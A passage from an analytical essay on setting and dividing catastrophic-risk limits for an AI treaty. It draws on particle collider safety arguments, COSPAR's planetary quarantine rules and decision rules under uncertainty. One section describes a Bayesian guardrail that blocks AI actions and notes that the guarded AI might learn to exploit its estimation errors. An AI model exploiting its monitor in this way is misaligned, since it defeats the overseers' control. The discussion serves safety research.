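Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel. This reply applies less well to advanced AI, because researchers have described ways it could cause a catastrophe.

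### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Physicists had a strong reason to think they couldn't, because cosmic rays constantly cause collisions at least as energetic on the Moon and elsewhere in space, and the Moon has survived them. In 1999, a team led by Arnon Dar used this kind of reasoning to assess the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. They put the chance at less than 2 in a billion per year that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical form of matter that might convert everything it touched.

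The calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the original argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see a long record of survival even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year. The reassuring conclusion held up despite the flaw, which illustrates why P(X | not A) can be far below 1.

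The same effect makes the rule of three less reliable for human extinction, because anyone who counts past human extinctions will find none, whatever the true probability was. The effect is weaker for catastrophes that leave many survivors.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create dangerous black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded in 2008 with three arguments. Several theories imply that such black holes would vanish at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they also shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. And if they did both, black holes created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails, so the three together are much stronger than any of them alone.

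Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A figure this small hardly matters, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger.

Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from such a decision, out of a world population of 6.5 billion, the parties to it would have to believe that the probability of disaster was below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. A limit of 1 in 1,000 for AI is thousands of times looser, but AI has no equivalent of the cosmic ray evidence, because no comparable process has already occurred in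 nature.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Instead of a panel, a computer could compare many theories with the data and use the most worrying one that remains plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a guardrail for AI systems. Before a system acts, the guardrail would estimate an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if the bound was too high.

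The method ranks the theories from most to least probable, given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let δ be the chance of failure that the user will tolerate. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every point in time,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

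Bengio and colleagues designed this method for single actions, but it can be illustrated with the three assessors. If each assessor's view is a theory with a prior of one third, and δ is 5%, then α has to be just below 1/60. All three theories start in the set, so the bound is initially the pessimist's 1 in 10. If decades are independent and the only evidence is that no catastrophe happens, the pessimist's theory drops out after 33 decades, or after 70 if δ is 1 in 1,000. The method replaces an arbitrary decision about whom to exclude with a rule, but with only this evidence, the rule takes centuries to lower the bound.

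The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list, so it doesn't apply if none of the assessors has thought of the right account of an AI catastrophe. Choosing α also requires some idea of the true theory's prior probability, which nobody knows. A simpler version of the bound applies to independent draws from an unchanging source, but it holds only after "enough" data, and the theorem doesn't give the amount.

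Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple computer game. An agent has up to 25 turns to choose among ten options with unknown payoffs, and a payoff above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely set off the explosion but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail blocked little and the agent often set off the explosion. Values in between did about as well as a guardrail that used the average over all the theories.

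The agent in this game starts with 1,024 equally likely candidates for the truth, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 1 in 20,000. The settings that carry a guarantee therefore block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among the unsolved problems. They also note that a real system could only approximate the probabilities, and that the AI it guards might learn to exploit the errors.

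### Confidence in AI safety cases

Another kind of argument is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. According to Murray and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their research and governance. Some researchers have tried to assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine these into an overall level of confidence.

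Murray and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. Suppose a safety case needs 20 supporting claims to be true, and reviewers are 99% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If nobody knows how the claims are related, the chance could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. To be 99.9% confident that all 20 are true, reviewers would need to be about 99.995% confident in each.

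If there is an 18% chance that some claim in a safety case is false, and the case gives no reason to think the system would be safe anyway, the argument-failure formula puts the upper probability of catastrophe at 18% or more. The actual probability may be lower, since the system may be safe for reasons the case doesn't cover.

Murray and colleagues believe that their method can still support confident conclusions. It resembles the misuse models that Jackson and colleagues described, in which a computer combines ranges of values by repeatedly sampling from them. Such a method has an advantage over a list of true-or-false claims, because a small error in one input changes the result slightly instead of invalidating the whole argument. But the final range still depends on whether the model includes the right scenarios.

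### Stacked caution

Using a cautious value for every input can make the result meaningless. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for British nuclear operators, gives the example of a radiation dose calculated by multiplying three quantities. If analysts set each quantity ten times worse than their best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate.

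Too much caution can also cause harm. In one case in the guide, a site overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep the door shut while fuel was there. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the interlock. Overcautious analysis can also lead to unnecessary inspections that expose maintenance workers to more radiation, or delay the removal of dangerous material. An AI treaty might have a similar problem if every country's bound stayed far above the limit whatever the country did, because adding safeguards would then not improve its verdict.

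The guide recommends making the overall result cautious without making every input cautious. It does this by using values around the 95th percentile for some inputs, typically two, and averages for the rest.

A rough calculation shows why the guide's rule is reasonable. Suppose each of the three quantities has a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times its median. If they are independent, the 95th percentile of their product is about 54 times the product of the medians. Setting all three at their 95th percentiles gives 1,000 times the product of the medians, which is nearly twenty times too high. The rule gives about 270 times, which is still conservative.

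However, if the three quantities always rise and fall together, 1,000 is exactly right. The steps of an AI-assisted attack may well be related in this way, so the guide's rule could be too optimistic for them.

An assumption that is cautious for one measure can also be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior that is worst for the claim "the failure rate is below p" is generally not the worst for the average failure rate, so an analyst who reuses it may understate the average. The parties would have to agree on which quantity to bound before anyone could choose cautious assumptions. The nuclear guide also calls for analysts to identify every cautious and optimistic assumption in writing. Reviewers of a treaty could then replace the disputed assumptions and see how much the bound changed.

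## Dividing a limit among countries: the planetary quarantine case

If an agreement among states limits the world's total risk, someone has to decide how much of that risk each country may cause. Scientists tried this in the 1960s for the risk that spacecraft would carry microbes from Earth to Mars. If such microbes spread there, nobody could be sure whether life later found on Mars had begun there. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body founded in 1958, set the limits that the United States and the Soviet Union had to meet.

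### One limit for a whole planet

COSPAR's best-known limit was a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating Mars. The wording of its resolutions, quoted in the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, supports 1969 as the year it adopted this limit. Lawrence Hall, then at NASA, gives 1964 in his chapter *Planetary Quarantine*, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* (Harrison and North, 1973) gives 1966. The 1964 resolution sets limits for single spacecraft. A lander had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying even one living organism, and an unsterilised flyby or orbiter could have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident. Only the 1969 text limits the chance of contaminating a planet over the whole "period of biological exploration", which was to end in 1988.

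The earlier dates may reflect the aim behind the 1964 figures. *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) explains that those figures came from a calculation that aimed at 99.9% confidence of finishing a large number of experiments before contamination. Another possible source of confusion is that by 1969 COSPAR had also set 1 in 1,000 as the limit on the chance of an organism being aboard a single lander, as Steg and Cornell report in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*.

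The planetary quarantine figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 apply to different events. If a released organism has a 1 in 100 chance of contaminating Mars, as early calculations assumed, a lander with a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying one has at most a 1 in a million chance of contaminating the planet. Yet two histories of the policy, both written by lawyers, treat the move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 as a tenfold change in one limit. *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (Tennen) dates the change to 1969, and *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology* (Sterns 1999) dates it to 1978. An AI treaty could cause the same confusion if it didn't define precisely which event its limit applies to.

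The 1 in 1,000 limit covered all spacefaring nations together. Each nation received a fraction and divided it among its missions. In the United States, Hall explains, NASA's quarantine authority based the shares on COSPAR's estimate of how many flights could cause contamination. Its method generally favoured flybys and orbiters, which could often comply through reliable guidance equipment, without the expensive decontamination that landers needed. Mariner 4, a flyby, got 4.5 in 100,000, and each of the two Viking launches planned for 1975 got 1 in 10,000. The two launches together therefore used a fifth of the limit for Mars shared by all countries.

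The shares depended on guesses about how many missions would fly. A 1965 calculation assumed 60 landers and 30 other missions to Mars, while one from 1967 assumed 64 flights by 2000. A country that wants a larger share under such a system has a reason to announce more missions than it will fly.

None of this was legally binding, as Tennen points out, because COSPAR's requirements were a form of scientific self-regulation. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does bind its parties to avoid "harmful contamination", but it sets no numerical limit and, as Sterns notes, leaves the meaning of the phrase unclear.

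### The Sagan-Coleman formula

To compare a mission with its share, NASA needed an estimate of the probability that the mission would contaminate Mars. It used a formula that Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman had published in 1965. Let m be the average number of living organisms that the spacecraft is expected to release, and g the probability that a single released organism survives, multiplies and contaminates a significant part of the planet. Then

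P(contamination) ≈ m × g.

The formula comes from assuming that the organisms' fates are independent. If the spacecraft releases k organisms, the chance that none of them takes hold is (1 − g)ᵏ, which is close to 1 − kg when kg is small. Averaging over the possible values of k gives 1 − mg, so the chance that at least one takes hold is about mg.

In 1970 an advisory board of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended 1 in 10,000 for g, the probability of growth. With that value, a mission whose share was 1 in 10,000 could release one organism on average. Engineers worked backwards from that limit to the cleaning and heating the spacecraft needed. They could count organisms before launch and test how many survived heat, vacuum or ultraviolet light. But the probability of growth depended on conditions on Mars that nobody had observed, and published estimates varied by as much as ten orders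 of magnitude between 1964 and 1978.

### What the organisms' fates have in common

Harrison and North objected to the formula's structure, not its values. They pointed out that much of the uncertainty about whether an organism would survive on Mars comes from not knowing enough about Mars, and that this ignorance applies to every organism aboard. Someone who learned that the first 99 organisms had died would lower their estimate of the hundredth's chances, so the organisms' fates are not independent.

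They illustrated this with an extreme case. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars suits every organism from Earth, and otherwise it kills them all. Then g is 1 in 10,000 for a single organism, and the chance of contamination is still 1 in 10,000 if the spacecraft releases a hundred. If the fates were independent, the chance would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or 1 in 100. Experts who agree completely about one organism can thus differ by a factor of a hundred about a spacecraft. Harrison and North thought the real state of knowledge lay somewhere between these extremes. In their intermediate example, the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 for one organism and rises towards 1 in 100, the probability that anything at all could contaminate Mars.

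Harrison and North use a thumbtack to make the same point, that a person's probability for one toss doesn't determine their probability for a series of tosses. Three people each give the tack a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. One has studied the tack and knows that it lands heads half the time, one knows that it always lands the same way but not which way, and one thinks every long-run frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Their probabilities for ten heads in a row are 1 in 1,024, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11, respectively.

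This kind of dependence makes the formula overstate the risk. Harrison and North also described a dependence that could make it understate the risk. A crash might release far more organisms than a soft landing and might happen far from the planned site, perhaps near the poles, where they thought liquid water was most likely. Suppose that 99 landings in 100 each release one organism with a 1 in a million chance of growth, while the other is a crash that releases 1,000 organisms, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The average number released is about 11 and the average growth probability across landings is about 2 in a million, so the formula gives about 2 in 100,000. The actual probability is nearly 1 in 1,000, more than forty times as high, because the large release and the favourable site occur together.

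Harrison and North asked what COSPAR had meant to limit. If it had meant the formula's output, NASA was complying, but that figure was only one of many possible indices of the threat, and it mattered because of an international agreement. An agreed index has some advantages for reviewers, since two countries can check the same multiplication even if neither believes the answer. But as the crash example shows, a mission with a low index can still pose a high risk.

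*Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars*, which North, Judd and Pezier (1974) wrote for a COSPAR meeting, tried to estimate the actual probability that Viking would contaminate Mars. It separated organisms that a landing pushed straight into the soil from those that shook loose or that dust storms wore off the spacecraft. The first group was a hundred times more likely to grow than those released by dust storms. The estimate was 6 in a million for each lander, about a sixteenth of the lander's share of the limit. North and colleagues also estimated a chance of a few per cent that further research would raise the figure above that share.

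### Bounds on the combined probability

The difference between one organism and a hundred is an example of a general rule. Suppose n developers each have a probability pᵢ of causing the catastrophe. Whatever the relationship between their failures,

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The combined probability can't be lower than the largest share, because a failure by that developer is already enough. It can't be higher than the sum, which it reaches only if no two developers can fail together. (If the sum is above 1, the upper bound is 1.)

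In the earlier example, a catastrophe required both safeguards to fail, so a shared cause of failure made it more likely. Here one failure is enough, so if each country's share of the limit is fixed, a shared cause makes it less likely that at least one country fails.

If twenty AI developers each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe over the decade, their shares add up to exactly 1 in 1,000, the limit used throughout. The combined probability is very slightly below that if the failures are independent, and 1 in 20,000 if all twenty always fail together.

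Developers' failures could have a shared cause if alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, turns out to be hard. Suppose failures happen only if alignment is hard, and in that case the developers' failures are independent of one another. In every row of the table, each developer has the same overall risk of 1 in 20,000.

| Chance that alignment is hard | Each developer's chance of failure if it is | Combined probability |
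|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 100% | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10% | 0.00044 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.05% | 0.000995 |

A shared cause lowers the total substantially only when it makes several failures likely at once. In the last row, the shared cause is quite likely, but each developer's safeguards are so good that two failures are improbable, so the total is almost the same as if the failures were independent.

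The upper bound is the useful half of the rule for a treaty because the parties don't have to agree on how the failures are related. They meet the limit if the shares add up to no more than the limit and each developer's true risk is within its share. This also works with imprecise probabilities, since the upper probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the developers' upper probabilities.

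However, the shares may be stricter than necessary. If the twenty developers could only fail together, each could have a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the total would still be 1 in 1,000. But if the parties relaxed the shares on that assumption and the failures turned out to be independent, the total would be about 2%, twenty times the limit. A twenty-first share of the same size would also push the sum over the limit, so the parties must either keep some of the limit in reserve for new developers or have someone give up part of an existing share.

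Adding shares gives no protection if all the estimates contain the same mistake. Suppose every government calculates its developers' risk on the assumption that alignment is easy, and gets 1 in 20,000. Suppose there is really a 10% chance that it is hard, and that each developer would then have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. The reported shares still add up to 1 in 1,000, but the combined probability is

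0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 0.019,

or nineteen times the limit. Comparing the governments' reports with one another wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all agree.

Dependence also affects which safety measures are worth taking. If Mars either suits every organism or kills them all, reducing the number released from a hundred to ten achieves nothing. Similarly, if all AI developers would fail together, closing half of them would halve the sum of the shares but leave the actual risk unchanged. Research on the shared cause would be more useful, but countries would get no credit for it under a treaty that only added up shares.

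### Whether one country's restraint was worth the cost

Dividing a limit into shares works only if every country keeps to its share. The Soviet Union released little information about how it sterilised its spacecraft, and some American scientists suspected that one of them, Zond 2, had hit Mars. In *Planetary Contamination II*, Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967) argued that American precautions could not reduce the probability of contamination below the level the Soviets had already created. They wanted COSPAR to estimate the Soviet contribution and the United States to limit its own to some fraction of that. If the Soviets would not supply the data, they saw no logical alternative to looser American rules. They compared the problem to fallout from nuclear tests, where each nation's policy must also take account of what others do.

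Sagan and colleagues replied that you are not entitled to throw lighted matches into a dry forest just because the person ahead of you threw one. They argued that the first match might not start a fire, that American landers would look for the places on Mars most favourable to life, the equivalent of the driest part of the forest, and that a country that took precautions might persuade the other to do the same. They suggested giving the Soviets better sterilisation technology, such as batteries that could withstand the heat.

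Suppose the Soviet programme has a probability s of contaminating Mars, and extra care reduces the American probability by d. If the two risks are independent, the extra care reduces the combined probability by (1 − s) × d. With s at 10%, American care is still 90% as useful as it would be if the Soviets posed no risk. Sagan and colleagues accepted roughly this kind of reduction in usefulness, but thought it would justify only a small change in policy. Murray, Davies and Eckman would be right if Soviet microbes had almost certainly contaminated Mars already, or if the Soviets were sure to land living organisms there and contamination then depended only on whether Mars was habitable.

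Their argument is stronger when the goal is only to meet the limit. If Soviet missions alone exceed 1 in 1,000, the United States cannot bring the total back under the limit. A government that cares only about meeting the limit then has no reason to keep to its share, even though doing so would still make contamination less likely. An AI treaty would need to give countries credit for reducing risk even when the total exceeds the limit, or one country's breach could lead the others to give up.

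Some of the missing information arrived in the early 1970s, when Soviet scientists published papers describing sterilisation by gas and by heat. One paper mentioned that Venus spacecraft had been treated partly with heat. NASA's history *When Biospheres Collide* reports that the United States also withheld data, because some of its research took place at Fort Detrick, the army's biological warfare laboratory. Methods for killing microbes were useful for weapons as well as for spacecraft. AI companies and governments have similar reasons to keep the details of their safeguards secret.

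In 1969, Steg and Cornell left the Soviet programme out of their analysis for lack of information, and asked instead whether the limit was worth what had to be given up to meet it. They assigned 100 points to everything that 30 American landers might learn and 100 points to the loss from contaminating Mars. If every mission was equally valuable and each lander had a 1 in 100 chance of carrying an organism, the expected loss was 19.4 points. Delaying the programme by one mission to reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000 raised the expected loss to 21.7 points. They concluded that the limit might be too strict if meeting it caused delays. But when they made the loss from contamination ten times as large, the chance of carrying an organism at which it was best to go ahead fell by about a factor of ten. The same method would support a much stricter limit for AI, because a catastrophe that killed much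 of humanity would be a far greater loss compared with a delay.

### From a probability to a count of spores

COSPAR's limit lost its practical effect before COSPAR dropped it. In 1978 a committee of the US National Research Council set new growth probabilities. Those for Mars, based partly on data from the Viking landers, ranged from below 1 in 10 billion near the surface to below 1 in 10 million at the polar caps. Sterns writes that the new values for Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune removed any need to decontaminate spacecraft. The limit of 1 in 1,000 for each planet and the cleanliness of the spacecraft had not changed.

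The National Academies' 1992 *Assessment of the 1978 Report* shows how much could depend on this one factor. With the 1978 value for the Martian surface and rough allowances for organisms lost on the way, a spacecraft could carry about 100 billion organisms and still meet the limit. With the 1970 value of 1 in 10,000 and the same allowances, it could have carried about 100,000. The committee called the 1978 values subjective, although it thought the true values were probably even lower.

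An estimate should fall when evidence shows that a danger is smaller, and Viking had provided some evidence about Mars. But the formula would have allowed the same relaxation if the experts had merely changed their minds. Under the test for a reviewable commitment, the parties would have had to agree beforehand on what evidence could justify a new growth probability.

In 1984 COSPAR replaced the overall limit with categories based on destination and mission type. After further changes in the 1990s, a Mars lander without life-detection instruments could carry up to 300,000 spores on its surface, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. A lander designed to look for life had to be sterilised to Viking's standard, equivalent to 30 surface spores. Engineers can check the first standard by sampling the spacecraft before launch, and the second by confirming that they applied an approved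 heat treatment.

The new rules still depend on a judgement about growth. *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* points out that anyone who thinks a given number of spores keeps the probability of contamination below some level is assuming a value for the chance of growth. The spore count is also only a proxy for the microbes present. Technicians heat the samples and count what grows within three days, and such methods can miss up to 99% of the microbes in a population.

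### Yes-or-no decisions for icy moons

COSPAR kept a probability limit for icy moons such as Europa, which may have oceans beneath their ice. Under its policy as amended in March 2011, the chance that a mission delivers a living microbe able to grow there must be below 1 in 10,000. In 2012 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, advised against multiplying estimates together to meet that limit.

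The committee found that many of the factors overlapped. An earlier calculation for Europa had multiplied the fraction of organisms that survive the journey by the fraction that survive radiation near the moon. But the same hardy organisms tend to survive both, so multiplying the fractions can make the risk look far too small. The same error can occur when multiplying the failure probabilities of two safeguards that tend to fail together. The earlier calculation gave 3.8 in 100,000, comfortably below the limit, but the committee thought nobody could confidently estimate most of its factors to within orders of magnitude of their true values.

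Organisms on one spacecraft also share a landing site. If the spacecraft lands in an active area, where surface material sinks into the ocean, most of the surviving organisms could get there, but even a heavily contaminated spacecraft is harmless to the ocean if it lands elsewhere. The committee thought the chance of landing in an active area was the one factor scientists might estimate reasonably well.

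The committee proposed a series of seven yes-or-no questions about whether current data support particular reasons not to worry, such as the absence of conditions that life needs. If any of the first six answers is yes, the mission is exempt from strict procedures. If only the seventh is yes, sealed parts need moderate heating. If every answer is no, the mission needs stringent sterilisation, or the agency has to cancel it. The committee wanted an end to multiplying factors in this way unless data "unequivocally" established the value, variation and independence of every factor.

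This approach makes the reasoning easier to follow, and a country could pledge to follow the answers. But it sets no standard for how sure the experts must be before they answer yes. Suppose the correct answer to each of the first six questions is no, and the experts have a 1% chance of wrongly answering yes to each. Because one yes is enough, the bounds given earlier put the chance of wrongly releasing the mission between 1% and 6%. The chance of contamination may be lower, since a wrongly released spacecraft may do no harm, but the parties would need some other reason to believe that it was below 1 in 10,000.

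### From spacecraft to AI developers

The quarantine case resembles AI in the ways that made the limit hard to divide. Several states could cause a harm that would affect all of them, some of the relevant information was secret, and the estimates depended heavily on one poorly understood fact. For Mars, this was whether microbes from Earth could grow there. For AI, it may be how hard alignment is.

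Spacecraft were easier to regulate than AI systems. There were few of them, and an agency could count the organisms on each one and kill most of them with heat, so it could give definite instructions even when the formula behind them was disputed. Nobody has a comparable unit for measuring the danger of an AI system, or a method that removes a known fraction of it. Mars also stayed much the same while scientists studied it, so each mission could improve the estimate for the next, whereas AI companies keep replacing their models.

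AI developers also influence one another more than spacecraft do. A company that falls behind may cut its testing to catch up, raising its risk even if its government has approved the same written safeguards. A share calculated on the assumption that competitors remain cautious would then be too low. Two systems that are safe separately might also cause a catastrophe by interacting, and neither developer's share would include that risk. The total risk could therefore exceed the sum of the shares, so parties dividing a limit for AI would need to set aside part of it for such interactions. For instance, giving each of the twenty developers 1 in 40,000 would leave half of the 1 in 1,000 for harms that no single developer causes.

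## Worst-case and precautionary rules

When experts' estimates of the risk fall both above and below a government's share of the limit, the government still has to decide what its developers may do. A precise Bayesian would average the estimates and choose the option with the highest expected value. People who hold a set of probabilities need a different rule, and which rule they choose can affect the decision as much as the evidence does.

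### Four rules and one decision

Suppose the government is deciding whether to let developers train a much more powerful AI system. If they proceed at full speed, the country gains 10 units and faces a probability p of a catastrophe that costs 1,000 units. On a staged course, developers stop for tests after each increase in scale, which brings 6 units and cuts the probability of catastrophe to a tenth of p. Halting gains nothing and risks nothing. The expected values are

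proceed: 10 − 1000p

stage: 6 − 1000(p/10) = 6 − 100p

halt: 0.

The units are invented, and p can be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, the range of the three assessors' estimates.

| Option | Value if p is 1 in 100,000 | Value if p is 1 in 1,000 | Value if p is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 9.99 | 9 | −90 |
| Stage | 5.999 | 5.9 | −4 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Proceeding is best when p is below about 0.0044, staging is best from there to 0.06, and halting is best above 0.06.

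Under maxmin expected utility, the government finds the lowest expected value that each option has anywhere in the range, and takes the option whose lowest value is highest. The lowest values are −90, −4 and 0, so it halts. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out axioms for this rule and proved that anyone whose choices obey them acts as if maximising the lowest expected value over some set of probabilities. One axiom, about hedging, requires that a person who is indifferent between two bets should like tossing a coin to choose between them at least as much as either bet. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black might have no chance of winning, and so might a bet on yellow, but someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between the two colours has exactly a 1 in 3 chance, whatever the urn contains.

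Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of probabilities from a person's choices, so its width can reflect caution as well as ignorance. Two governments with identical evidence could therefore have different sets.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that people give some weight to the best case too. Applied to a range of expected values, his rule scores each option at

α × lowest value + (1 − α) × highest value,

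where α, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. With α at one half, proceeding scores about −40, staging about 1 and halting 0, so the government takes the staged course. It proceeds if α is below about 0.044 and halts if α is above about 0.6. In this example, choosing α amounts to choosing a probability, because the expected values all change in a straight line as p rises and none of them increases. Setting α at one half gives the same result as setting p at about 0.05. A government that turned to the rule because it couldn't justify an exact probability would then have to justify an exact α.

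Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in the same year, selects the option whose largest regret across the range is smallest. An option's regret at a given p is the expected value the government gives up by choosing it instead of the best option for that p. At the top of the range, where halting is best, proceeding has a regret of 90 and staging a regret of 4. At the bottom, where proceeding is best, staging has a regret of 3.99 and halting a regret of 9.99. The government therefore takes the staged course, whose largest regret is 4, compared with 9.99 for halting and 90 for proceeding.

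Regret depends on which options are being compared. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme of defences against dangerous AI, worth −5 + 120p. It would lose about 5 units at the bottom of the range and gain 7 at the top. Its largest regret is about 15, so the government wouldn't choose it. But with the programme included, staging's regret at the top of the range is 11, while the largest regret from halting is still 9.99, so the government switches from staging to halting. A state in a negotiation could therefore defeat the staged course by proposing a programme that nobody will adopt.

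Under Levi's rule, E-admissibility, an option passes if it has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set. All three options pass here. Levi allowed people to choose among the passing options by comparing their worst results, which in this case leads to halting. The staged course passes only because the set includes, as Levi thought it should, every compromise between the assessors. If the set contained only their three figures, proceeding would be best for two of them and halting for the third, so the staged course would not be E-admissible. A government that followed minimax regret would still take the staged course, although none of its three assessors would recommend it.

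None of these rules uses the limit of 1 in 1,000. At the top of the range, the staged course carries a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, ten times the limit. If the parties had agreed to compare the upper probability with the limit, a government that minimised its largest regret would break the agreement.

### The ends of the range

Most of these results depend on the highest estimate. The table keeps the lower end at 1 in 100,000 and changes only the upper end.

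| Upper end of the range | Maxmin | Hurwicz, α = ½ | Minimax regret | E-admissible options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| 0.005 | Stage | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed, stage |
| 0.05 | Stage | Stage | Stage | Proceed, stage |
| 0.1 | Halt | Stage | Stage | All three |
| 0.15 | Halt | Halt | Stage | All three |
| 0.2 | Halt | Halt | Halt | All three |

Under maxmin, only the upper end affects the choice in this example. If the most pessimistic assessor revised the estimate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, the government would move from halting to staging, even though 1 in 20 is fifty times the limit. Minimax regret also depends on the lower end. If it rose from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100 while the upper end stayed at 1 in 10, halting would have the smallest maximum regret because the government would have less to lose by halting.

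The ends of a range are usually its least well-supported part. An expert who says "somewhere up to 1 in 10" may have no reason to prefer 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 or 1 in 5, yet under maxmin the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 10 determines whether a country's AI industry stops. A government can check whether small changes to the ends would change the choice. Here, minimax regret leads to staging for any upper end from about 0.009 to 0.16, so that choice is fairly stable.

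### Precautionary principles in three parts

Lawyers and environmental regulators have dealt with the same problem through precautionary principles, which are rules for acting against a serious danger before the evidence is settled. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), divides each version into three parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what the decision-maker should then do.

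Versions of the precautionary principle can differ in the threats they cover, the uncertainty they allow and the action they require. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote in 1998, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment. It calls for precautionary measures even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

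Under the Rio version, the government in the example could not reject the staged course merely because its assessors disagree, but it could reject it for other reasons. Under the Wingspread version, the government would have to act, though the statement doesn't specify whether staging would be enough.

### Gardiner's core principle

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) is one of the clearest defences of a strong response. He argues for maximin, under which people compare options only by their worst outcomes, however unlikely those are. This rule is older than maxmin expected utility, and Gardiner limits it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which come from the political philosopher John Rawls.

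1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount heavily the ones they have.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes that they can hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

AI seems to meet the condition about probabilities only in part. The estimates are unreliable, but the three assessors agree that the probability is at most 1 in 10. Plain maximin ignores this information and compares only the worst outcomes. Proceeding and staging can both end in catastrophe, for totals of −990 and −994 units respectively, so plain maximin ranks proceeding above staging, although staging cuts the risk by nine-tenths. Maxmin expected utility avoids this odd result because the government still uses the probabilities that the evidence supports.

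Gardiner uses the condition about gains to answer the complaint that precautionary rules leave out what people give up. The economist John Harsanyi illustrated this complaint in 1975 with a person who has a poor job in New York and a good offer in Chicago. The person must refuse the offer under maximin because the flight might crash. But people know roughly how often aircraft crash and care a great deal about better jobs, so Gardiner's principle doesn't apply here.

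It may not apply to AI for the same reason. A patient with an incurable disease, or a poor country that expects AI to speed its growth, would consider the forgone gains important. Maxmin expected utility can handle this better than Gardiner's principle because it counts gains, though at the most pessimistic probability. If the staged course brought 11 units instead of 6, its lowest expected value would be 1, and the government would choose it over halting.

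The condition about outcomes is the easiest to meet, since hardly anyone would accept human extinction in return for faster growth. It also requires the cautious option to have a tolerable worst outcome, and Cass Sunstein's objection concerns this requirement.

### Whether precaution forbids every option

The legal scholar Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precautionary principles are paralysing because every course, including doing nothing, carries risks that they forbid. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of diseases the medicines would have treated. Halting AI might similarly leave people exposed to a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop.

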